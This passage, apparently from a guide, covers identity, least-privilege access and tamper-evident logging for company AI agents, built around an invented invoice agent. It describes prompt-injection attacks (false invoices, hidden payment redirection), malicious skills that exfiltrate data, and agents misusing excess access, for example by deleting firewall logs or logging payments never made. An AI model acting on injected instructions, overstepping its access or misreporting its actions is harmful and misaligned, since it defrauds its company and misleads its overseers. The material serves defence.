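With a delegation, the authorisation server should stop issuing tokens in the head's name, although existing ones may still work for a while. The agent could therefore lose access halfway through a task. It might have paid the €3,480 but not yet marked the invoice as paid in the ledger, and the next run could then pay the supplier again. For a planned departure, the company should stop new tasks, let the running ones finish, and then withdraw the delegation. If the company suspects the head of fraud, it should cut off access at once and have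 someone compare payments with the ledger by hand.

The new head then has to give a fresh approval. If an administrator only changed the name in the old delegation, the records would show an approval that the new head never gave.

### How far the standards have come

NIST accepted comments on its concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Besides SPIFFE and OAuth, Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, has published a summary of the comments on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is accepting feedback on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI".) NIST has yet to publish a draft project description, so companies have its list of suitable standards but no worked example to copy.

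NIST also asked for views on securing agents more generally. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the respondents that favour verifiable credentials for each agent and revocation at machine speed. Some of these respondents, including Okta, sell identity products.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has more detailed texts. By September 2026 its working group on identity for software had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change a great deal. The draft also relies on a format for software credentials that was unfinished in July. According to minutes from that month's IETF meeting, the group was still revising the format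 and hoped to finish before its next meeting, in San Francisco.

There are several other competing drafts. One of them, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), combines OAuth extensions to cover delegation through several agents. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed or replaced.

People who work on these standards disagree about how much is missing. Jeff Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft the IETF group adopted, argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the parts already exist and that companies have an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. Otsuka and colleagues think more engineering alone will not close the gaps, and point to the lack of a deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegations. Lombardo's view fits the invoice agent well, because one company controls every system the agent uses and can make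 them all accept the same tokens. Otsuka and colleagues' argument is stronger when the chain includes another company's agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own authorisation rules, last revised on 28 July 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), if an agent calls a protected tool server without a token, the server refuses the call and directs the agent to the right authorisation server. The agent then requests a token there for that particular tool server. The tool server must reject tokens issued for any other system and must not pass tokens on. A malicious mail tool therefore could not use the agent's token at a payment system that follows the rules.

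These rules leave two gaps for the invented company. First, authorisation is optional in MCP, and the rules apply only to connections over HTTP, the protocol that websites use. A tool server on the same computer as the agent takes its credentials from its environment, which may mean a fixed key in a settings file. Second, the rules provide for identifying only the application that connects, and one application may run many agents. Before the July revision, Otsuka and colleagues described identity as deliberately outside MCP's scope. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's developer software, but this does not show how many tool servers require a token.

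### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Companies can already buy products that give agents their own identities. Microsoft's documentation for Entra, which many organisations use for staff sign-ins, describes three kinds of record for agents. A blueprint is the template for a kind of agent. An agent identity belongs to one running instance made from that template, and several identities can share a blueprint. An agent's user account lets the agent act as a user in software that requires one. The invented company could create one blueprint for invoice handling and a separate agent identity for each office that uses it.

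Microsoft fitted these records into logs designed for people and ordinary software. When an administrator creates an agent identity, the log entry reads "Add service principal", as for any other program, and creating an agent's user account produces "Add user", as for a person. The agentType field distinguishes agents from people and other programs, and another field links each agent to its blueprint. Agent sign-ins may be spread across all four of Entra's sign-in logs, but administrators can filter for them.

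If a company exports the logs to its own monitoring software, Microsoft's programming interface returns two of the agentType values, including the one for an agent's user account, only if the export request includes a special line. Without that line, the software may not recognise those accounts as agents.

The label also depends on someone setting up the agent as an agent. Today the invoice agent signs in as the clerk, so Entra would mark it "notAgentic", the value for ordinary users and programs. A filtered list of agents would omit it, and an administrator could assume the list is complete. These logs cover sign-ins and account changes, so the company still needs the payment system's own record to see what the agent paid.

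### What a valid credential leaves open

Even the fourth arrangement does not stop prompt injection. If a fraudster hides text in a false invoice telling the agent to skip the bank check and pay €3,480 to a new account, and the agent complies, the certificate is still genuine and the token still names the head of accounts payable. The record correctly shows that A-014 made the payment, but not that it was following a fraudster's instructions.

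Tying a token to one transaction helps with some attacks. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which can fix details such as the amount, so a thief could not use a token for €3,480 to pay €34,800. But if the agent has already accepted the false invoice, the token will contain the fraudster's bank details. The company would need another safeguard, such as a payment system that refuses any account number not in the supplier database.

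The company's bank can check the credentials that the company uses for its account but, unlike the company, it cannot look up who owns agent A-014 or whether the delegation is still in force. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells a product to address this problem, point out in *Provable Authority* that the problem is older than AI agents. A finance director's authority may also have changed since the bank last heard about it.

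Carleton's draft proposal would let another organisation verify which platform vouches for an agent and for which customer. The other organisation would still have to trust what the platform says, and the draft includes no signal that an agent has been permanently retired. NIST's project will not resolve these problems soon, because its first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the EU's digital identity wallets are designed for citizens.

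Better technical proof would still leave legal questions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so. For example, if company rules let the head of accounts payable approve payments only up to €2,000, the authorisation server could still have issued a valid token for the €3,480 payment.

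## Working out what data and systems each agent can reach

A payment system that pays only into accounts listed in the supplier database can stop a false invoice, provided the agent cannot change the database. The invoice agent's register entry lists mail, purchasing, payments and the ledger but not the supplier database. However, the entry covers only the systems the company meant the agent to use. An agent's effective access, which is everything it can read or change directly or through other tools and agents, is usually wider than that.

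*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a site for storing code, and asks for a summary of the open issues in one project. The assistant needs two read-only tools for this. If the programmer signs in with an older type of token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every project the programmer can open.

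The invoice agent has the same problem because it uses a clerk's login, which includes permissions the clerk never uses. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), 2.4 million users of business applications used less than 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Oso sells permission software, and its figure describes accounts that agents may inherit, not agents themselves. Some of the unused permissions may also be needed at year-end. Even so, an agent that uses an employee's login probably gets far more access than its task requires.

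### What the person, the agent and the task all allow

When an agent acts for someone, a well-built system permits an action only if the person, the agent and the task all allow it. In set notation, where ∩ means "what these have in common":

permitted access = person ∩ agent ∩ task

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires systems to check every action against both the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it at that moment.

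Suppose a recruiter asks the recruitment agent to rank the applicants for a warehouse manager's job. The personnel system holds 40,000 files, and 100 of them concern this vacancy. Of those, 80 are applications and 20 are interview notes and salary offers. Five of the applications come from the recruiter's own colleagues, so another recruiter handles them.

| Limit | Files allowed in the whole system | Files allowed for this vacancy |
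|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: own vacancies, except colleagues' applications | 1,500 | 95 |
| Agent: applications for any vacancy, but no notes or offers | 9,000 | 80 |
| Task: this vacancy only | 100 | 100 |
| All three | 75 | 75 |

The agent may open 75 files. If the system ignored the recruiter's limit, the agent could also open the five colleagues' applications. If the system ignored the task, the agent could open applications for all the recruiter's other vacancies.

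A service account with broad permissions can let an agent show people records they are not allowed to see. Suppose the agent signs in with an account that administrators created for nightly backups. The personnel system checks only that account's permissions, so it gives the agent access to all 40,000 files, including payroll. The recruiter could then ask the agent for the five applications that the system would refuse to show the recruiter directly. Security staff call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its wide permissions for someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this.

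The rule offers less protection in the case of the invoice agent, because the agent acts for the head of accounts payable, who has wide permissions. The company therefore has to set narrow limits for the agent and the task.

### Drawing the access map

Agents can also act through other agents and tools, so the company needs a map of these connections. Each agent, tool, data store and system is a point on the map. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first can read, change or send requests to the second. If a data store contains a password, an arrow runs from the store to the system the password opens.

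To find an agent's effective access, list everything one arrow away from it, then everything one arrow away from those points, and continue until the list stops growing. For the invoice agent, the result might be:

| Arrows away | What the agent can reach | In its register entry? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk's mailbox, purchasing, payments, ledger | Yes |
| 1 | Bank-details agent | Yes |
| 1 | Shared finance folder and staff expenses, which the clerk's login also opens | No |
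| 2 | Supplier database, through the bank-details agent | No |
| 2 | The bank's reporting site, through a password in an old email | No |

The bank-details agent only needs to read the supplier database, but it can also change it, because it shares a service account with several programs, one of which updates suppliers' details. A fraudster can exploit this by sending a false invoice with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The invoice agent passes the note on, and the bank-details agent enters the new account number in the database, compares it with the invoice and reports a match. The payment system then takes the number from the database and pays the fraudster €3,480.

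A reviewer who checked each agent separately could easily miss this path, because the invoice agent's entry does not mention the supplier database and the bank-details agent has no access to payments. Once someone has seen the path, it is easy to close by giving the bank-details agent its own read-only token in place of the shared account.

The map can overstate access. An arrow between two agents means only that one can send the other a request, and the second agent might refuse to change the database. It is safer to assume it would comply, and Parkinson and colleagues treat every model, sub-agent and tool server as potentially hostile. The map can also understate access, because tools may hold credentials that nobody has listed. Parkinson and colleagues regard a reliable account of effective access as an unsolved research problem.

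Some permission systems already store access as a graph of this kind. Ibrahim and Li use OpenFGA, open-source software based on a Google design, which decides whether a user may open a file by following the relationships between the user and the file. They add agents and delegations to the graph, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds". A company could use such a graph to look for unintended access paths, but only among the systems it has connected to the graph.

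### Prompt injection and other uses of excess access

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions together with the emails, documents and web pages it is working on, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, until developers began to send commands and data separately. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, thinks that preventing prompt injection probably requires a similar separation, but that permissions would remain a problem even then.

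An attacker can hide any instruction in text that an agent reads, so the agent's purpose is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that malicious text in a public GitHub project could make an agent read its user's private projects and publish them. This could happen even if the user's request had nothing to do with the private projects, because the agent had access to them.

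Removing unnecessary tools does not prevent every attack. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a banking agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice also contains hidden instructions to redirect another regular payment, for a Spotify subscription, to the attacker. The agent needs the same tool for both changes, so to block only the attack, the permission must specify which payment the agent may change and how.

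Agents can also misuse excess access when nobody has attacked them. Users extend agents with "skills", downloadable packages of instructions and code. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed that 6,590, almost 10%, took actions beyond the user's task. One skill, meant to record working hours and draw a graph, also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history. Some of these skills may be malicious and others careless, and the figure does not show how many companies use them.

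Agents sometimes choose a more powerful tool than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Someone who steals an agent's access token can use the agent's access without misleading the agent. This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, a website chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Drift held OAuth tokens so that it could turn conversations with visitors into sales leads in Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, investigators found that the intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

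Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. They queried customer accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. On an access map, each of these keys would add an arrow from Salesforce to another system. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained.

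Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that the company had disabled Drift's connection by 27 August and all other Salesloft connections by the next day. Salesforce's core platform accepted the tokens because they were valid. Salesforce and Google agree that the theft did not result from a weakness in that platform.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers also stole tokens for services other than Salesforce, such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025). On 9 August, the attackers used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues note that these tokens worked only for accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, so the attackers could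 not read the rest of a company's mail.

### Combining permitted sources

An agent can sometimes work out a fact that none of its sources contains. Suppose the ledger shows that wages for a five-person team fell from €21,000 in October to €17,400 in November, and the staff directory shows that one member left at the end of October. If nothing else changed, that person earned €3,600 a month. An agent with access to both sources could work this out without opening the payroll files.

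Tallam uses the term "aggregation inference" for deducing information by combining sources. People can do this too, but an agent can compare far more sources, and the person who receives its answer may not know which ones it used. Tallam cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking tasks that together break company policy. The attack had a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios.

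The three-set rule does not prevent this, because the agent is allowed to read each source. A company can forbid certain combinations, such as team wages with the list of leavers, and record which sources the agent used for each answer. But someone has to think of each dangerous combination beforehand, and Tallam considers the general problem unsolved.

### Remedies and their costs

A token can limit an agent to the permissions its task needs. The invoice agent does the same job each time, so a person can write its permissions once. For agents with varied work, software has to choose the permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this with 15 permissions in an invented company, giving riskier permissions more weight. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access.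 Adding a small language model that chose permissions from the task description increased this to 84.4%.

However, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than double the limit Noyan had set for practical use. The 84.4% also includes these wrongly removed permissions as a reduction in risk. Noyan also tried banning dangerous combinations of permissions, but the bans added no measurable benefit to the model's choices. Without the model, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

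Tokens can be narrower still if users describe their tasks precisely. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes permitting only the operations that a user's request implies, and tests this on 100 tasks and 634 improper calls. If a user asks the agent to post in the "necessary channels" without naming them, the system blocks the agent's calls.

If a system checks an agent's permissions only at the start of a task, it misses any that are withdrawn later. Checking at every data request solves this, but can stop an agent halfway through a task, as withdrawing a delegation can. Tallam also describes a business platform that was supposed to limit users to one workspace. When the link to the workspace failed, the software continued without the limit, so users could reach material outside their workspace even though no attacker was involved. The engineers changed the software to refuse requests when the link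 fails.

Agents can complete more tasks under stricter access checks. Sharma and colleagues tested five systems that decide whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. Two of them allowed almost the same share of unnecessary access, weighted by possible harm, but the share of tasks agents completed was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly stricter one. A company choosing such a product should test both how much unnecessary access it allows and how many ordinary tasks it blocks.

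Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule that an agent may not have untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information or make changes all in the same session. The rule still applies after the agent gives up access to the data, because the model may retain what it has read. The invoice agent breaks this rule because it reads suppliers' emails, sees bank details and makes payments.

The company could split the work between an agent and a separate program. The agent would read the email and copy the invoice number, amount and account number into a fixed form. The program would receive only the form, check it against the order and the supplier database, and pay. An instruction to change the database would not fit into any of the fields. A genuine note that the invoice covers two orders would not fit either, so a person would have to handle that invoice. A false account number would still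 fit, so the program would still need to check the database.

In August 2025, Salesforce began requiring human confirmation before its agents took actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. It warned customers that agents would ask them more often. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But an invoice agent that makes a payment every ten seconds would produce 360 requests an hour, too many for one person to check properly. Approval is better suited to rare actions that are hard to undo. For example, an employee can ring a supplier before approving a change to its bank details.

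### When the needed actions are not known in advance

Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody knows exactly what a task will require. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its permissions, and that different ways of reaching the same goal may need different permissions. In the case of the packaging supplier's mistyped order number, a permission list based on the usual steps would let the invoice agent look up an order by its number, but not search by supplier and amount. The agent would have to pass the invoice to a person. That delay is tolerable for an occasional invoice, but an agent whose tasks are all different would be interrupted constantly.

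There may also be no single smallest permission for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's programming interfaces, where any of several permissions may authorise the same call and the developer chooses one. For example, an agent may need to read one file it created. One permission might let it read every file, while another might let it read and change only the files it created. Each allows something the other doesn't, so the company has to decide which unneeded access would do less harm.

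Language models do not reliably choose the right permissions for agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites research in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included others they did not need. It also cites a test in which models tended to give their sub-agents too much access to shared workspaces.

Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions for short periods. An agent starts with a small permanent set and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. In their example, permission to read has a weight of 1 and permission to write has a weight of 3. An agent can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. The cost, leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, is:

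cost per minute = total weight of borrowed permissions × risk multiplier

The multiplier depends on how many of three elements are present: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information or make changes. It is 1.5 for one element and 3 for two, and the system blocks any request that would add the third.

Suppose an agent has to repair code in a public project, where anyone can post text. Read access uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access introduces a second element, so the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Holding both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If the agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for another six, it uses 93 units, including the surcharge. The agent can see these figures before it chooses a plan.

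These figures come from an illustrative simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would respond to the costs. Even if an agent ignored the costs, the budget would still limit how long it could hold extra access. The budget would not limit the harm in the same way, because an agent can leak a confidential file within seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want systems to forbid actions with irreversible effects or require approval each time.

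The invoice agent could have permanent permission to look up orders by number and temporary permission to search by supplier, but it would be forbidden to change the supplier database. After a few months, the owner could make frequently used temporary permissions permanent and remove unused ones, except those needed at the end of the year. Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can add up to excessive access. The owner should therefore redraw the access map before approving each addition, because a new permission may complete a path that begins with another agent.

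## Recording what each agent did

The invoice agent's owner needs to see which temporary permissions the agent used to decide which ones to keep. This requires an action log, a time-ordered record of what an agent did, under what authority and with what result. Suppose the agent has its separate account by the January deadline, and on Monday 1 February 2027 the packaging supplier sends another invoice for €3,480, again with a mistyped order number.

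### What one entry contains

The log entry for the payment might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 2027-02-01, 09:03:01, UTC+1 |
| Agent and version | Invoice agent, A-014, version 3.2, copy 7 |
| Person represented | Head of accounts payable |
| Task | T-2291: invoice in email 5512 |
| Tool and inputs | Payment system: pay €3,480 to account ending 4417 for order 40781 |
| Permission used | Make payments, up to €5,000 |
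| Result | Accepted, payment 88213 |
| Approval | None required below €5,000 |
| Caused by | Entries 3 and 4 |

The log needs separate fields for the person and the agent, or it would have the same fault as the clerk's login. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Entra's audit log, which has one field for whoever initiated an operation and another for whoever performed it, and an agent can appear in either.

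A version number helps only if someone updates it whenever the agent changes, and an engineer who edits one line of the instructions may forget. The program that runs the agent can also record a fingerprint of the instructions, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes whenever the text is edited. Otsuka and colleagues list such a fingerprint among the typical ways to identify a configured agent.

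The permission field should show what the agent was allowed to do when it acted. Tallam argues that a reviewer should be able to judge each access without replaying the work or looking up current permissions, which may have changed since. The approval field should never be blank, because a blank could mean either that the payment needed no approval or that nobody recorded one.

The result field holds the reply the agent received, which can be wrong. Tallam found that the software on the business platform whose workspace limit failed also reported the failed step as a success. The "Accepted" reply at 09:03 means only that the payment system took the instruction. If the bank rejects the payment that afternoon, a later entry has to record the rejection and link back to the 09:03 entry.

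The run produces eight entries. All belong to task T-2291, name the head of accounts payable and needed no approval, so the table omits those fields.

| No. | Time | Agent | Tool and inputs | Permission used | Result | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:11 | A-014 | Mail: open email 5512 and PDF | Read invoices mailbox | Opened | Arrival of email |
| 2 | 09:02:19 | A-014 | Purchasing: look up order 40718 | Look up orders | No order found | 1 |
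| 3 | 09:02:27 | A-014 | Purchasing: search by supplier and €3,480 | Search orders (temporary) | Order 40781 | 2 |
| 4 | 09:02:35 | A-014 | Bank-details agent: check account ending 4417 | Request a check | Match | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 09:02:41 | A-015 | Supplier database: read account number | Read account numbers | Account ending 4417 | 4 |
| 6 | 09:03:01 | A-014 | Payment system: pay €3,480 | Make payments | Accepted | 3, 4 |
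| 7 | 09:03:06 | A-014 | Ledger: mark invoice as paid | Update ledger | Updated | 6 |
| 8 | 09:03:12 | A-014 | Mail: send confirmation | Send email | Sent | 6 |

The log should keep entry 2, even though it looks like a failure, because without it nobody could tell why the agent searched by supplier and amount. Refused requests belong in the log for the same reason.

The program should write the payment entry in two parts, one before it sends the request and one when the reply arrives. If it crashes in between, the log still shows that a payment was under way, so an employee can check with the bank before the next run pays the supplier again.

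The program fills in the last column from its own record of what it gave the language model before each request. The column therefore shows which results the model had received, but not whether it relied on them, which is harder to determine.

### Three places to record

A company can record a tool call in the agent's own program, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the system that carries out the request.

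| Place | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | Every step, including work on local files and the text the model read | Steps just before a crash; anything an intruder does elsewhere with the agent's credential |
| Gateway | Each request that passes through it, and the reply | Work inside the agent; calls that bypass the gateway |
| System acted on | What changed, whoever requested it | The steps that led to the request; often, data that someone only read |

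Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, on the blog of the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that a gateway alone does not provide a complete record of what an agent did, because planning, searches and local tools may never pass through it. The agent's own program can record those steps, but that record is the easiest to corrupt. A fault in the agent may also affect the log, and an attacker who controls the program can write any entries they like.

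Each record can expose gaps in the others. Suppose the gateway gives every payment request a number and the payment system stores that number with the payment. On Monday evening, a program matches the invoice agent's payments across the three records:

| Agent's log | Gateway | Payment system | Payments | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 211 | Normal |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | The agent crashed before writing the entry, or someone deleted it |
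| No | No | Yes | 1 | Someone used the agent's credential without going through the gateway |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | The agent logged a payment it never made |

The three totals are 212, 213 and 214. The agent's log is missing three payments and contains one that never happened, so an auditor who compared only the first and last totals would think it was missing two. The payment that appears only in the payment system is the most worrying, and the company can prevent a repeat by making that system accept requests only from the gateway.

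Matching records are reassuring only if they are independent. If the gateway copies its entries from the agent's log, the two will match even when the log is wrong, and an administrator who can edit all three records can make them match. The bank statement is a useful fourth record because nobody inside the company can change it.

Matching can also reveal work that the agent should have done but didn't. The draft European logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. In the invented company, that could be an invoice that arrived on Monday and was neither paid nor refused by Tuesday evening.

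### Joining the steps of several agents

The bank-details agent keeps its own log, so entry 5 is stored separately from the other seven. A trace links them by attaching two identifiers to each request, one for the whole task and one for the step that made the request. When the invoice agent calls the bank-details agent, it sends "T-2291" and "4". The bank-details agent copies both into its own entry before it reads the supplier database. A search for T-2291 then finds all eight entries, with entry 5 placed under entry 4.

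If any program along the way drops the numbers, entry 5 still exists but nothing links it to this invoice. An investigator who had only the times could easily pick the wrong entry at the end of the month, when twenty copies of the invoice agent may request checks within the same second.

Tallam wants a trace to show who started the work and what they were allowed to do, which agent delegated to which, what data each agent read, and which results an agent combined into the final answer. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities before a takeover. The agent that gathers documents cannot open a restricted memo about a possible large debt. Another agent writes the summary from the remaining documents, and the analyst may assume it is complete. A trace that includes the refused request would show what was missing.

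### OpenTelemetry and the draft logging standard

Logs are easier to join if every program uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for traces and other operating data. Its conventions for AI cover creating an agent, running it and calling a tool. They also cover MCP connections, so a trace can continue from an agent into a tool server. Wang notes that the software running the agent has to produce these records.

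The conventions are better suited to finding faults than to accountability. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every record of an agent's run to name the operation and the model provider. It requires the agent's identifier and version only where these apply or are available. None of the required or recommended fields covers the person the agent acted for, the permission it used or any approval, so the invented company would have to add its own fields for these.

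Engineers looking for faults also often keep only a sample of traces. One in a hundred, chosen at random, may be enough to find out why an agent is slow, but there would be a 99% chance that the company had discarded the trace of any particular disputed payment. The company therefore needs to log every payment and every other change an agent makes.

The field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the revisions, one of which replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing software not to switch to newer names by default, so two agents in one company may use different names for the same fact. A search for one name would then miss the other agent's records. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository, and the old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only links there. Wang found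 that on 21 August the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. Greptime found no public date for a stable version. A company can use the conventions now, but it should note which version each agent follows and test its searches after every update.

ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on logging for AI systems in general, focuses on how an organisation decides what to record. In CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the text sent out for a vote in November 2025, a log entry typically includes a time, source, event type, content and severity level. The draft makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. The log must make it possible to trace connections between events where managing the risk requires it and the technology allows it.

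The draft also requires documentation that many companies would otherwise skip. The documentation has to justify the choice of events and the accuracy of the timestamps, and specify what the system does when the log runs out of space. The safe response for the invoice agent is probably to stop making payments. A recruitment agent that only reads applications could perhaps finish its current ranking before stopping.

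According to the draft's introduction, developers often cannot know what is important to log until a system is running. In the invented company, nobody would have thought of recording searches by supplier and amount before the agent made one. The owner should therefore review the list of logged events after the first few weeks and again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

Companies cannot yet certify their logs against a finished standard. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European standard built on it had gone out for comment. In July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), still listed both as under development. Catalogue entries give publication dates of 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 and 30 May 2027 for the standard built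 on it.

### Detecting changes to the log

An administrator who had diverted a payment could edit the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

fₙ = H(eₙ, fₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, fₙ is its fingerprint, and H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a code of fixed length. Because each fingerprint is used to calculate the next, a change to one entry affects every later fingerprint.

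A simplified version can be worked by hand. Let each entry be just an amount in euros. To get its fingerprint, add three times the previous fingerprint and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous fingerprint is 0. For payments of €3,480, €1,200 and €950:

- f₁ = 3,480 + 3 × 0 = 3,480, which gives 480
- f₂ = 1,200 + 3 × 480 = 2,640, which gives 640
- f₃ = 950 + 3 × 640 = 2,870, which gives 870

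Now someone changes the second amount to €1,250. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprints gets these results:

| Entry | Amount in the log | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €3,480 | 480 | 480 |
| 2 | €1,250 (was €1,200) | 640 | 690 |
| 3 | €950 | 870 | 020 |

If the forger replaced the fingerprint 640 with 690, entry 3 would no longer fit, but replacing 870 with 020 as well would make the whole log look consistent. To catch this, the company needs a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the forger cannot reach, for example with its outside auditor. The altered log would end in 020, which would not match the 870 in the copy. The company can also use the copy to detect whether someone has deleted the newest entries. Without it, the deletion would leave no sign, because no later entry depends on them.

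The simplified rule is too weak for real use. It would miss a change from €1,200 to €4,200, because 4,200 + 1,440 = 5,640 also ends in 640. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

A digital signature on each log entry adds protection, provided the agent cannot sign for itself. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* recommends signing each action with a key the agent does not hold, linking each signature to the previous one, and storing the signed records out of the agent's reach. Its author is building a product that does this. An ordinary log is still useful evidence if it agrees with the payment system and the bank statement, so the article goes too far in saying that a log someone could silently alter has no evidential value.

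Fingerprints show whether anyone has changed an entry since the log received it, but they don't reveal entries that are missing or were false from the start. If the invoice agent makes a payment and its program never writes an entry, the next entry links to the previous one in the log, and every fingerprint is correct. Missing and false entries can be found only by comparing the log with other records, as in the Monday evening match.

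### How much to keep

Suppose the 80 agents that the company knows about each run 500 times a day and make 25 tool calls per run:

80 × 500 × 25 = 1,000,000 entries a day

An entry like the one for the payment takes up about 2 kB. Adding the full text that went into and came out of the model might bring it to 50 kB. Over 183 days, roughly the six-month minimum that the EU AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems, the totals are:

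| What the company keeps | Per day | In 183 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic entries, 2 kB each | 2 GB | 366 GB |
| Entries with full text, 50 kB each | 50 GB | 9,150 GB, or about 9 TB |
| Basic entries, plus the text of each run stored once (100 kB per run) | 6 GB | 1,098 GB, or about 1.1 TB |

An agent usually sends the model the whole history of the task again at each step, so if every log entry includes the full text, the log holds the supplier's email up to 25 times. The last row is much smaller because the text is stored once per run, with a reference to it in each entry. The 100 kB figure is an assumption, and agents that read long documents would need more.

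Nine terabytes fits on one large hard disk, so space alone is rarely a good reason to discard text. Searching the text quickly costs more than storing it, and the text is the most sensitive part of the log because it may hold bank details, job applications and other personal data. OpenTelemetry records instructions and messages only if a company turns this on. Some products can remove them later. According to Wang, TrueFoundry's gateway can strip inputs and outputs from the traces it sends to other software while keeping the model's name and response times.

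If a log leaves out all the text an agent handles, some attacks will be impossible to explain. For example, if an invoice emailed as a PDF contains a prompt injection, the log's basic entries might show that the agent made a payment without checking the bank details, but only the invoice would show why. The mail system already holds the PDF, so the log can store just a hash of the file and a reference to the email. An investigator can then confirm that the PDF in the mailbox is the one the agent read, as long as nobody has deleted it.

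The company can safely leave passwords and access tokens out of the log, where anyone who read them could act as the agent. It can shorten account numbers to the last four digits if another system holds the full number. It might keep the full text of every run that ends in a payment, a refusal or an error, and of only a sample of other runs. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would also let a company log more often during a cyberattack. Whatever it chooses, the company should keep every basic entry for payments and other changes.

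### The agent's own explanation

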